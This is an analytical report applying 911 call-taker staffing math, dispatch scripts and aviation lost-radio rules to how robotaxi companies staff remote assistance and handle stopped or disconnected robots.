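Ten more operators helped a great deal on one date, but on the other, one extra operator was not enough to offset a 6 percent rise in calls. The numbers exclude operators on the non-emergency line, who answer waiting 911 calls before calls on their own line.

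The figure of 100 operators a day is hard to check because the department doesn't publish the handling time it used. If each operator works eight hours, about 33 would be at their consoles at any time, which would fit calls of a little under five minutes. On the same assumptions, only about 11 would have been on duty on the best of the four days, too few to handle the load. Erlang C predicts that the queue would then grow forever. It didn't, partly because the non-emergency operators helped and presumably also because callers gave up. The department received 2.95 million 911 calls in 2024 and answered 2.40 million, so nearly one in five went unanswered. Los Angeles can use the formula to work out how many people to hire, but not to predict how a center this short of staff will perform.

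I would also distrust the 100 as a target, because the department calculated it from an average hour. Calls in a large city are not spread evenly through the day, so the right number is the sum of separate calculations for each of the 24 hours.

Atlanta came much closer to the standard but still missed it. Its average answer time in 2025 was 10.52 seconds, down from more than 24 in 2023, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025). But the center answered only 82.73 percent of calls within 15 seconds and 84.88 percent within 20, so about one caller in seven waited more than 20 seconds. If the other callers waited five seconds on average, the slow group must have averaged more than 40. The 15-second and 20-second percentages are close together, as expected under Erlang C. Neighboring Cobb County answered about 95 percent of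 calls within 15 seconds.

### Empty chairs

Nobody seems to keep a reliable national record of answer times. One reason may be that few agencies track their own compliance. After ten years of consulting around the country, Berdan said he could probably count on one hand the agencies that do. *America's 911 dispatchers are straining under pressure* (Duncan, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of callers are left on hold each year and attributes this partly to understaffing.

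The best-known staffing figure comes from a survey of 774 centers in 48 states. International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *America's 911 Workforce Is in Crisis* (2023) put their average vacancy rate at about 25 percent from 2019 to 2022. That figure is less reliable than it looks because the survey calculated "vacancy or attrition rates" by comparing the number of employees who left each year with the number authorized. A center that lost a quarter of its staff and replaced them all would have a rate of about 25 percent but no vacancies. The centers also chose whether to respond. Still, 71 percent of them had used mandatory overtime, and they most often gave work hours as the reason people quit.

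A newer survey by NENA and Carbyne, which sells 911 technology, found that 74 percent of centers had open positions in 2025, down from 82 percent a year earlier, according to EMS1 (2025). It also found that 22 percent of new trainees failed. The shortage persists, and in November 2026 VTDigger's *Where is your emergency?* (2026) described the strain on the remaining staff in Hartford, Vermont.

Even a few vacancies sharply reduce the share of calls answered on time. By the Erlang C formula, leaving one of the small center's six chairs empty cuts the share answered within 15 seconds from 92 percent to 80, and leaving two empty cuts it to 53. Overtime can fill the chairs for a while, but it also gives staff a reason to quit.

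Hiring relieves a shortage slowly. Los Angeles takes about a year to train an operator. Of the 144 it hired in 2024, 66 had qualified by late October 2025 and 28 were still in training, which suggests that the other 50 had left the program. The department had 92 vacancies then.

### How many seconds for a robot

An answer-time standard fits remote assistance best of the staffing rules considered so far. A robot that asks for help is like a caller, and the agent who answers is like a call-taker. The standard doesn't require anyone to decide how many robots a person can supervise. If better software halves the number of requests or a new city doubles it, the company can adjust its staffing without a regulator having to rewrite a ratio. The standard doesn't suit robots that somebody has to watch continuously, because the clock starts only when a robot asks for help.

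The 15 seconds shouldn't transfer. For three-minute emergency calls the exact number hardly matters, but it matters a lot for short requests. Suppose a robot center gets 360 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, which is also 3 erlangs. The seats needed to answer 90 percent in time would be:

| Answer 90% within | 911 calls of 3 minutes | Robot requests of 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6 | 6 |
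| 15 seconds | 6 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 4 |

In this example, letting calls wait a minute saves the robot center a third of its seats but gains a 911 center nothing, so the robot company has a reason to argue for a longer limit. A car stopped across a junction probably needs a shorter limit than a delivery robot on a wide sidewalk. It probably also needs to go to the front of the queue, just as staff answer 911 calls before anything else under NENA's standard.

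The rule also has to define which requests count toward the response time. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before an agent has replied. Those requests resemble abandoned 911 calls, except that the car has usually solved the problem itself. If a company counts them as answered on time, it can report a high score while the cars that are still stuck wait for minutes. The rule should cover the requests that a person had to handle, and companies should report the rest separately.

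The rule should also require the company to publish its share for the worst 15 minutes as well as the overall share. Requests that arrive together because of a shared cause, such as a power cut, would need a separate plan because they violate Erlang C's assumption of independent arrivals as badly as calls about an explosion do.

Utah's experience suggests that the rule should set the required result and leave the staffing formula to the company and its auditor. A minimum of two agents also makes sense, because when a lone agent takes a long call, nobody covers the queue.

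Without the companies' request counts and handling times, outsiders can only estimate the load from assumed values. At Waymo's February 2026 rate of about 2,400 rides an hour, one 30-second request per ride would create a load of about 20 erlangs, and its 70 agents would be more than enough. One two-minute request per ride would create 79 erlangs, more than 70 agents could handle, and the queue would keep growing.

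## Who asks the questions: call-takers, radio dispatchers and scripted protocols

The Erlang C formula applies only to call-takers, who answer the phone. Radio dispatchers, who send the crews, are limited mostly by how much talk a radio channel can carry.

### One call, two people

Suppose a woman calls because her husband is struggling to breathe. The call-taker confirms the address and phone number first, so a crew can find the couple even if the line drops, and then asks what happened. The dispatcher who handles ambulances for that part of the city reads the address and the problem in the shared file. While the call-taker is still asking whether the man can speak, the dispatcher picks a crew and sends it, then radios any important later answers to the crew.

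Dispatching a crew while the call-taker is still questioning the caller saves time. In *Enforcement Dispatch Systems Operations Analysis*, a manual for American police departments, Reilly (1981) added up the average times when each step waits for the one before. Answering takes 6 seconds, questioning the caller 60, passing the details to the dispatcher 8, waiting for a gap on the radio 8, and giving the crew its orders 18, for a total of 100 seconds. If the dispatcher can read the essentials on a shared screen 20 seconds after the call is answered, the crew has its orders after 6 + 20 + 8 + 18 = 52 seconds, and the call-taker doesn't have to rush the caller.

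Separating call-taking from dispatching requires a second seat. In *Simplified Call Center Staffing*, Duggan (2013), a consultant who became a communications operator, counts 1.7 employees for every full-time position in a round-the-clock center. Staffing one call-taker and one dispatcher on each of three shifts would therefore take about ten employees. A rural county that gets a few calls an hour can't justify that, so one person does both jobs.

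Some centers have separate seats for call-taking and radio dispatch but too few people to keep the jobs apart. According to testimony from Stearns County, Minnesota, when the call-taker is busy, the next calls go to the radio dispatcher, who can't listen closely to the radio while on the phone. The testimony describes this as a frequent occurrence throughout the day and a significant safety risk for officers, who depend on the dispatcher. Calls have also become longer because a state law has required staff since July 2021 to work out whether to send the police or a mental health crisis team.

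In Norway, registered nurses answer the medical emergency number and ambulance staff run the fleet, according to *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*.

### How much talk a channel can carry

Duggan calls dispatch staffing static and call staffing variable. A center with four radio channels needs four dispatchers at all hours, even quiet ones, while the number of call-takers can vary with call volume. The number of channels depends on how many officers one dispatcher can handle, which Duggan leaves to the department to judge.

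APCO International's *Guidelines to Defining and Staffing the Dispatch Position* explains that a standard number of units per dispatcher is hard to set because dispatchers' duties vary. A dispatcher may handle police, fire, ambulances or a mix. Some also answer emergency calls, and fire dispatchers may watch alarm panels. A dispatcher on a channel reserved for records checks and tow trucks can serve many more units, with less stress, than one who runs patrol cars.

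Reilly limited the talk instead of the number of units. He counted exchanges, each a complete back-and-forth such as an officer reporting that a job is finished and the dispatcher acknowledging it. An exchange usually averages 11 to 18 seconds. Only one exchange can take place on a channel at a time, so the channel behaves like a call center with one call-taker:

Average wait = U × T / (1 − U)

U is the share of time the channel is busy, and T is the length of an average exchange. For exchanges of 15 seconds, the formula gives:

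| Share of time the channel is busy | Exchanges per hour | Average wait to speak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 3.8 seconds |
| 30% | 72 | 6.4 seconds |
| 40% | 96 | 10 seconds |
| 50% | 120 | 15 seconds |
| 60% | 144 | 22.5 seconds |
| 80% | 192 | 60 seconds |

Reilly recommended that a radio channel be busy no more than 30 percent of the time on average. Peak traffic is about twice the average, so a channel that averages 30 percent reaches about 60 percent at its peak. He set 10 seconds as the longest acceptable average wait. He said a department needs a new radio plan immediately if it has spread its traffic evenly and its channels are still busy more than 40 percent of the time. Many departments were already at 40 to 50 percent.

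These thresholds came from what more than twenty police agencies routinely achieved, and Reilly offered no evidence that officers came to harm above them. The formula also treats exchanges as unrelated, which fails during a car chase, when everyone on the channel has something to say. An officer in serious trouble can break in, but only by talking over somebody else. The mix of radio traffic has also changed since 1981, because officers can now run many records checks on a computer in the car. The same calculation can still be done with new measurements.

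The number of radio exchanges a dispatcher can handle limits the number of patrol cars they can serve. A dispatcher who can handle 72 exchanges an hour can serve 18 cars if each needs four exchanges an hour, but only nine if each needs eight.

Radio work also loses the efficiency of pooling. In Reilly's example, a channel carries 130 exchanges an hour at 15 seconds each, so it is busy 54 percent of the time. He splits it into two channels with a dispatcher each, and the average wait falls to about 5.6 seconds. If the two dispatchers could take exchanges from a single queue, as call-takers do, the average wait would be about one second by the Erlang C formula. Departments accept the longer wait because the crews on a channel need to hear one another and the dispatcher has to know where each of them is.

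Call-takers and radio dispatchers in the same room can therefore have very different workload targets. APCO wants call-takers busy 80 to 90 percent of the time, while Reilly wanted the radio busy no more than 30 percent. Dispatchers spend much of the other 70 percent reading, typing and choosing crews. The rest is left free in case an officer suddenly calls for help. A robot company would need the same slack for anyone responsible for a particular set of robots.

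### What the script does

Large centers standardize the questions as well as the seats. The most widely used script for medical calls in English-speaking countries is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which usually runs as software that puts the next question on the call-taker's screen. For the man who can't breathe, it would work roughly like this:

1. The entry questions establish where he is, what happened, how old he is, and whether he is awake and breathing. If he isn't breathing, the call-taker skips ahead, sends help and starts CPR instructions.
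2. The call-taker picks a chief complaint from a numbered list. Breathing problems are number 6.
3. Key questions written for that complaint follow, such as whether he is alert and whether he can speak between breaths.
4. The answers produce a code made up of the complaint number and a letter from A (least severe) to E (most severe). Breathing problems with severe distress are 6D, for which the system advises an ambulance with lights and sirens.
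5. The call-taker reads out instructions for the caller to follow until the crew arrives.

The main alternative, common in the Nordic countries, is criteria-based dispatch. Call-takers also work from a list of complaints and signs of urgency, but they rely on experience to word and order their questions.

The code describes the patient, and the center decides what to send for each code. Quebec uses the MPDS questions with its own priority scale, according to Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*. In June 2023 an expert committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered it for 24, without having to change the questions or retrain call-takers to ask them.

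### How often the code is right

Nicoletta and colleagues compared the codes for 96,099 ambulance calls around Quebec City with the paramedics' later decision on whether the patient needed urgent transport. About 20 percent did. They tested Quebec's priorities and also the standard ones, which treat the letters C, D and E as urgent. Under the standard priorities, every 1,000 patients would divide like this:

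| | Needed urgent transport | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded urgent | 183 | 537 | 720 |
| Coded non-urgent | 20 | 260 | 280 |

The script gave an urgent code to 90 percent of the patients who needed urgent transport, but three out of four urgent codes went to patients who turned out to be stable. Researchers call this error over-triage and the opposite error under-triage. Nicoletta and colleagues report under-triage of 7.2 percent, which is the 20 missed patients as a share of the 280 given a non-urgent code. Those 20 are 10 percent of the 203 patients who needed urgent transport, which is the more relevant figure for patients.

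Paramedics' decisions are an imperfect check. A crew that treated a patient successfully at home might then drive to the hospital without sirens, so some apparent false alarms may have been real emergencies. The study also left out patients who refused transport, many of whom were probably not very ill.

Errors are concentrated in certain complaints. Under Quebec's priorities, more than 90 percent of the urgent codes for back pain went to stable patients. Of the 107 people with allergic reactions who got a non-urgent code, 19 needed urgent transport. The 2023 changes raised the share of urgent patients with an urgent code from 94.4 to 95.5 percent in a year, but lowered the share of stable patients with a non-urgent code from 25.6 to 22.6 percent. Because stable patients are far more numerous, there were roughly ten more unnecessary urgent runs for each additional urgent patient identified.

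The evidence doesn't settle whether a strict script works better than an experienced questioner. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies and rated nearly all the evidence low or very low in quality. MPDS in Perth, Australia, identified 93 percent of time-critical patients. Criteria-based dispatch in Switzerland identified 86 percent of severe cases, but the Swiss study used a different severity scale. Each system correctly gave about half of the less serious cases a lower priority.

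Cardiac arrest is the sternest test, because the patient may die within minutes and the caller can start CPR if told how. The studies in the review found these shares of arrests recognized on the phone:

| Place | Method | Arrests recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Priority card index | 66% |
| Japan, first study | New local protocol | 73% |
| England | NHS Pathways, a scripted system | 76% |
| Copenhagen | Criteria-based | 81% |
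| Southern Sweden | Criteria-based | 86% |
| Japan, second study | New local protocol | 93% |

None of these places used MPDS. The results also vary as much between two places with criteria-based dispatch, or between two with new Japanese protocols, as they do between methods. Call-takers can recognize more arrests by treating more calls as arrests, so the recognition rate means little on its own. In England, only about 27 percent of the calls coded as cardiac arrest were actual arrests.

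### The case against the script

In *LAFD dispatchers waste time getting 911 callers to start CPR*, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported on an internal fire department study, which found that call-takers had to ask a series of scripted questions before they could send a crew or give CPR instructions, and that CPR often began after the point when brain death starts. One question required frantic callers to make a difficult judgment about the victim's breathing. People in cardiac arrest often gasp for a while, and a relative may well mistake this for breathing.

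Los Angeles later replaced MPDS with its own system. The share of cardiac arrest calls in which callers gave CPR under instruction rose from 43 to 57 percent, and the first crew arrived after about 355 seconds instead of 370. The new system was also a standard protocol, so these results are evidence against a slow script but don't show that call-takers would do better without one.

Scripts also struggle with vague cases. Bohm and Kurland describe a study of stroke patients in Salt Lake City in which call-takers had classified more than one in ten as "sick person" and about another one in ten as falls. Once the call-taker has picked "fall", the key questions are about the injury. An experienced nurse might hear slurred speech in the background and change the line of questioning.

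Clinical experience has not reliably helped. In Sweden, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* found that dispatchers working alone identified a larger share of the most urgent patients than dispatchers supported by a nurse. The two groups of patients weren't directly comparable, because 45 percent of those assessed by dispatchers alone were in the most urgent categories, compared with 33 percent of those assessed with a nurse's support.

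Defenders of scripts reply that most of the harm comes from ignoring them. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, a Danish audit that drew on almost 200,000 calls, identified 18 potentially preventable deaths, and in 13 of them the dispatcher had not followed the protocol. The audit cites a Norwegian study in which call-takers followed their protocol in 75 percent of calls. If Danish dispatchers comply about as often, departures from the protocol were nearly three times as common among these deaths as in ordinary calls. Auditors who know that a patient died may look harder for departures, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

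HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatch protocols and cardiac arrest* cites a 2004 study that found a 200 percent increase in correctly identified cardiac arrests after London's ambulance service adopted a version of MPDS. If that refers to the share of arrests recognized, the service had been recognizing at most a third of them, so it had a lot to gain from any structure. The article also describes a comparison of Richmond, Virginia, which used MPDS, with Oslo, which used criteria-based dispatch. Richmond sent ambulances faster, but the cities did not differ on most other measures, and chest compressions began after about four minutes in both.

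Some call-takers like the script for the most urgent calls. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, one said that cardiac arrest was "actually the easiest because that's when the protocol actually works", which suggests that other calls fit it less well. Another liked that the help callers got didn't depend on who answered. The evidence suggests that a script raises the standard of the weakest call-takers and helps everyone in the clearest emergencies, provided it is short, but does much less for a confusing call. Adding more questions is a poor solution, since *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, an English study, concluded that extra terms would mainly produce more false alarms.

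### Checking the recordings

The strongest practical argument for a script is that a reviewer can play the recording afterward and mark each question as asked, skipped or reworded. Critics of criteria-based dispatch complain that its open conversation makes it hard to tell whether the call-taker followed the guidelines.

American dispatch centers do little to check their call-takers' work. A survey of more than 1,900 centers, *Telephone CPR Instructions in Emergency Dispatch Systems*, found that 46 percent reviewed at least a tenth of their recorded calls and 23 percent listened in on at least a tenth of live ones. Only 7 percent reviewed the ambulance crews' records. Most centers could therefore tell whether a call-taker followed the script, but not whether the answer was right.

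The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* measures performance by time, such as the median time from the start of a call until the call-taker recognizes a cardiac arrest. It also lists acceptable reasons for not giving CPR instructions, such as a caller who refuses or isn't with the patient. Without this list, reviewers would blame call-takers for calls that nobody could have handled better.

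### Waymo's two groups

On a 911 call, a trained person puts scripted questions to a frightened, untrained caller, whereas in a Waymo operations center the car's software sends a fixed question and a trained person answers it. Remote assistance therefore already has a script, and the engineers who write the car's prompts do the same job as the people who write MPDS.

Waymo also divides its staff, by type of event. Roughly half of its agents are in the Philippines and the other half are in Arizona and Michigan. Only the American half includes the Event Response Team, which handles collisions. In a 911 center, two people instead work on different parts of the same emergency at once.

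According to the NTSB, a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked and hit a student on foot. The student walked to the curb with minor injuries. An agent on the team in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

That agent was the 911 caller, but MPDS assumes that the caller is near the patient and can say whether the person is awake and breathing. An agent in Michigan has to judge that from the car's cameras and cannot do chest compressions. The American Heart Association's list treats a caller in another place as a valid reason for not giving CPR instructions. If the injuries had been worse, the agent might have helped most by finding a passer-by or rider who could follow the instructions, perhaps by using the car's speakers.

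It would also have been too much for one agent, who would have had to talk to the 911 call-taker, calm the people at the scene and decide whether moving the car was safe. The 911 split between call-taker and dispatcher carries over best to this kind of case. For any crash with a possible injury, one agent should handle the people and another the car, with both working from the same screen. A second agent will usually be free if the company keeps enough on duty. One agent is enough for minor damage such as a scratched bumper.

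### Eastbound on East Oltorf Street

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop, and an empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

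After the Waymo stopped, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet said why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driver's license or saw an outdated picture, but both explanations seem weak. Waymo's agents without American licenses work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The delay from Waymo's American centers is typically a fraction of a second, and the bus had its signals on from before the question was sent until after the agent answered. Seeing human drivers pass the bus may have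 influenced the agent.

The wording probably didn't help, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the object was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. If the object is a parked yellow truck, the car has to go around it or wait forever. If it is a school bus whose signals are hard to see, the car can stay where it is until the bus leaves. Separate questions would have let the software respond differently to each answer. Like the Los Angeles question about breathing, the prompt called for a conclusion rather than a report of what the person saw, such as whether a red light was flashing.

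Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses had a different cause. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles, the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that an August 2025 software release had made cars stop for a school bus and then set off too early, because the software concluded that the car was in the bus's way. Police had issued 12 citations, and Waymo updated every car by November 17. In January, by contrast, the updated software stopped and asked a human, whose answer sent the car on.

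The update has not ended the problem. The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on January 14 and, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one on March 25. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry should separate the cases in which an agent answered wrongly from those in which the software acted without consulting an agent, because retraining agents won't fix the latter.

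### Two letters instead of one

MPDS codes are a good model for robot requests, and a robot company could adopt similar codes more easily than a 911 center did, because the car's software can assign the code before a person gets involved. Waymo already sorts requests by type to find an agent with the right certificate. Quebec's practice of separating the code from the response is also worth copying. Every city could use the same codes but set its own priorities, so a city with trams could treat a blocked tram line as urgent.

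But an ambulance code rates only the harm from delay. The letter D, for example, means that a patient may be harmed if help is slow. A robot request also needs a rating for the harm a wrong answer could cause. The question in Austin could have waited, because the car was lawfully stopped, but a wrong answer could have killed a child.

| Request | Cost of a slow answer | Cost of a wrong answer | Sensible handling |
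|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cabin clean? | Low | Low | Any free agent |
| Which way around a van blocking the lane? | High if traffic is stuck behind | Moderate, since the car can refuse an unsafe path | Front of the queue |
| Are the school bus's signals off? | Low | Very high | Stay stopped; two agents must agree before the car moves |
| Stopped on a railroad crossing | Very high | Very high | Senior agent at once, ahead of everything else |

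Two agents who look at the same poor video can make the same mistake, so the second should see a later picture or a different camera. This adds a few seconds and sometimes makes a stop longer than necessary. Ambulance services accept far more waste when they send urgent crews to three stable patients for every patient who needs one.

Companies should also stop timing agents on questions where a slow answer does little harm. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, according to McNamara's letter to Markey. Timing is reasonable for a cabin check, but it gives an agent looking at a school bus a reason to hurry.

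### What to review

Waymo makes better use of recordings than most 911 centers. It logs every interaction, audits the logs regularly, uses samples in monthly coaching sessions and trains new agents on playbacks of real events. Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software and links the session to that specialist.

Random samples will miss most rare questions, though. Suppose agents get 20 questions a week about school buses and answer one in 100 wrongly. If reviewers sample 2 percent of all requests, they will see one of these answers about every two and a half weeks and a wrong one about every five years. A company should review every answer in the rows of the table where mistakes are most serious, preferably on the same day, and sample the others.

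Reviewers also need to know what was really there, and the 7 percent figure shows a gap in this information at American 911 centers. A reviewer who sees only the video that misled the agent may make the same mistake. In Austin the bus had its own cameras, and the school district reported the incidents. A robot company could compare each answer with what the car recorded in the next few seconds, when it was closer and had a better view. It should also make it easy for schools, police and bus companies to send in their own recordings.

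When an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends the agent's certification and requires remedial training. Interiano says Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. Suspending a careless agent protects the next car, but if the question was badly worded, the next agent will get the same question. The Danish auditors had a protocol to compare each call with, so they could ask whether the dispatcher or the protocol had failed. For each wrong answer, a robot company should record the exact prompt, the picture the agent saw and how often other agents had answered the same prompt wrongly, and it should rewrite any prompt that agents repeatedly get wrong.

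## What happens while nobody answers: lost radio contact and the stopped robot

Some requests will have to wait no matter how many people a center has on duty. How much the wait matters depends on what the aircraft, patient or robot does in the meantime. Aviation has a rule for the extreme case, when the pilot and controller cannot hear each other at all.

### A pilot without a radio

Airliners normally fly under instrument flight rules, on a route and at an altitude that a controller has cleared. The rule for radio failure on such flights is section 91.185 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *IFR operations*. A pilot who can see well enough to fly visually does so and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise the rule settles three things:

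1. The route is the last one the controller assigned. If there is none, the pilot flies the route the controller said to expect, and failing that, the one in the flight plan.
2. The altitude is the highest of three: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that stretch of the route. A pilot assigned 8,000 feet would climb to 10,000 to cross a stretch with that minimum, then return to 8,000.
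3. The descent toward the airport begins as close as possible to the time the controller gave for further clearance, or to the arrival time worked out from the flight plan.

According to FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers handle the flight assuming the pilot is following this rule. The pilot also sets the transponder to code 7600 to alert radar controllers that the radio has failed. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way, because they know where the silent one is going and roughly when it will arrive.

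The timing rule also covers aircraft that are waiting. A controller who can't take an arrival yet may send it to a holding pattern, an oval around a fixed point, with each lap taking about four minutes at lower altitudes. The controller gives the pilot a time to expect further clearance, and if the radio fails, the pilot leaves the pattern at that time.

Fuel limits how long an aircraft can wait. U.S. regulations require a flight under instrument rules to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to another airport if the forecast calls for one, and then fly for 45 more minutes at normal cruising speed. A crew that expects to hold plans extra fuel for it, so the crew knows how much fuel the wait will use and when it must end.

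The rule still depends on having a pilot on board. The FAA acknowledges in its manual that no regulation can cover every radio failure, and it expects pilots to use good judgment in situations the rules don't cover, whereas a robot that loses contact has only the behavior its engineers gave it.

### A patient who can't hold

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10 percentage points for every minute without CPR or a shock from a defibrillator, according to a rule of thumb in American Heart Association guidelines. Bystander CPR slows the loss to about 3 to 4 points a minute. These figures apply when someone sees the person collapse and a shock can correct the heart rhythm. Other patients start with much lower odds.

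If a defibrillator arrives after six minutes, a patient who gets no CPR loses 42 to 60 points. If a call-taker gets the caller to start chest compressions after three minutes, the loss is 30 to 42 points. The instructions save 12 to 18 points by making the wait less harmful, even though the ambulance comes no sooner. The three minutes before compressions start are half the wait but account for about 70 percent of the loss, which is why slow questioning does so much harm.

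Robot companies can reduce harm by answering sooner or by having the robot wait somewhere safer. They can decide in advance where a robot will wait, which an emergency call-taker cannot do for a caller.

### When stopping isn't safe

Robotaxi companies rely on the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state a vehicle reaches when it can't continue. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE, defines the term and sorts automated vehicles into levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

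The definition requires the stop to reduce the risk of a crash but sets no minimum standard for where the vehicle stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the standard's levels, has pushed for four years to add one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argued that a car should arguably count as level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not. Such a car depends on a person to complete the drive, even if that person is in another state. He wrote this after the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, but the argument also applies to a single car on an ordinary day.

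The standard already partly supports Smith's position. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out that SAE gives stopping in the lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from a minimal risk condition. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, they judged this fallback unsafe.

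Reporting rules may not cover these stops. The United Nations text on automated driving requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach the required condition. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise that text, the text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place, a term it doesn't define.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents of this kind from news reports and public records. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as intended but still partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026 a Waymo stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to the hospital, and it got in the way of an ambulance. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences, according to Axios' *Shooting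 chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The collection shows how such stops go wrong but not how often, because nobody reports the stops that cause no trouble.

A rule that cars must always leave the lane would also be dangerous. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and began to pull over with the person trapped underneath. The car had alerted Cruise's remote center but didn't wait for a reply, and it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The Waymo that hit a student in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until an agent directed it to the curb. Staying there was the better choice because the car couldn't be sure where the student was. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, because a careful driver would also stay put after hitting someone.

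### If the link drops halfway

Several companies told Senator Markey what their vehicles do without a connection. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's move to a safe position or stay in one, and the company may send field staff if nobody can solve the problem remotely. Nuro said only that its vehicle comes to "a safe state". Tesla and May Mobility did not describe a fallback for a lost connection. Markey's office noted that the companies that described a fallback assumed the car can get off the road without help.

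That assumption is weakest when the car has already asked for help. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, a remote operator guides a car through construction work that its software can't handle. If the connection fails halfway, the car is left on a stretch of road its software was never designed for. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can stop safely by itself, using a separate system built for that purpose. A company following this rule would have to work out how the car would get out before letting it enter, as an airline does when it loads enough fuel to reach a second airport.

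### Drones, delivery robots and machines with legs

A flying drone can't stop and wait indefinitely, because hovering drains its battery. Military drones may fly to a safe area or land by themselves when they lose contact, according to Axios's account of Missy Cummings's work. Many consumer drones let the owner choose in advance whether the drone will hover, land or return to its takeoff point. Returning along a planned route is the closest robot equivalent of the lost-radio rule, provided other aircraft operators know the route. Landing on the spot is also predictable, but the drone may come down on a highway. Large unmanned aircraft have their own transponder code, 7400, for a lost control link.

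A delivery robot on a sidewalk can usually wait for a long time without harming anyone, as long as it leaves room for a wheelchair to pass. On a crossing it has only until the light changes. In 2025, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and blocked a fire truck on its way to an emergency (Tandon et al.). The best protection is for the robot to start across only if it can finish without help.

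Stopping a two-legged robot safely is harder still. Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe because brakes lock the joints, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls without power. Even standing still drains the battery, and holding a heavy box heats the motors. A robot waiting for an answer could reasonably put the box down, step away from anyone nearby, and sit or kneel while it still has enough charge to do so slowly. This won't work for a home robot helping someone out of a chair, since letting go could injure the person. That robot has to be able to finish or reverse the movement unaided, because even a quick answer from a remote agent would come too late.

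### Working back from the harm

The tolerable delay is the time before waiting itself does harm. An answer-time standard for robots should start from it and subtract the time the agent needs to solve the problem and the time the robot needs to move:

Longest wait for an answer = tolerable delay − handling time − time to get clear

A 911 center can stop timing a call when someone picks up, because the call-taker can start helping at once. A stopped car keeps blocking the road after an operator answers, so its delay should be timed until it moves.

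The tolerable delay for a robot car stopped in a traffic lane can be estimated from the traffic. If 600 cars an hour use the lane and can't get around the stopped car, one joins the queue every six seconds. Ten cars at 25 feet each fill a 250-foot block, so the queue reaches the junction behind after a minute. With 300 cars an hour, it takes two minutes.

Take the robot center from the discussion of 911 staffing, with 360 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, and assume a robot needs 5 seconds to get clear once it has its answer. The company wants to answer 99 percent of requests before the longest acceptable wait runs out. The Erlang C formula then gives these staffing levels, if every robot waits in the same kind of place:

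| Where the robot waits | Tolerable delay | Longest wait for an answer | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the curb, with a passenger getting late | 10 minutes (assumed) | 565 seconds | 4 |
| In a lane, 300 cars an hour | 2 minutes | 85 seconds | 5 |
| In a lane, 600 cars an hour | 1 minute | 25 seconds | 6 |
| On a crossing, just before the light changes | 20 seconds (assumed) | None | No number is enough |

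A company whose cars reach the curb before requesting help could run this center with four agents instead of six. Staffing can't fix the last row, because the agent needs longer to solve the problem than the robot has, so the robot's behavior has to change.

These numbers are optimistic because they use the average handling time. A request that takes two minutes will overrun in either of the lane examples even if an agent picks it up immediately. A careful company would instead subtract the time its slower requests take. An ambulance coming up behind a stopped car can also suddenly cut the tolerable delay to almost nothing, so the car should raise the priority of its request when it detects the siren.

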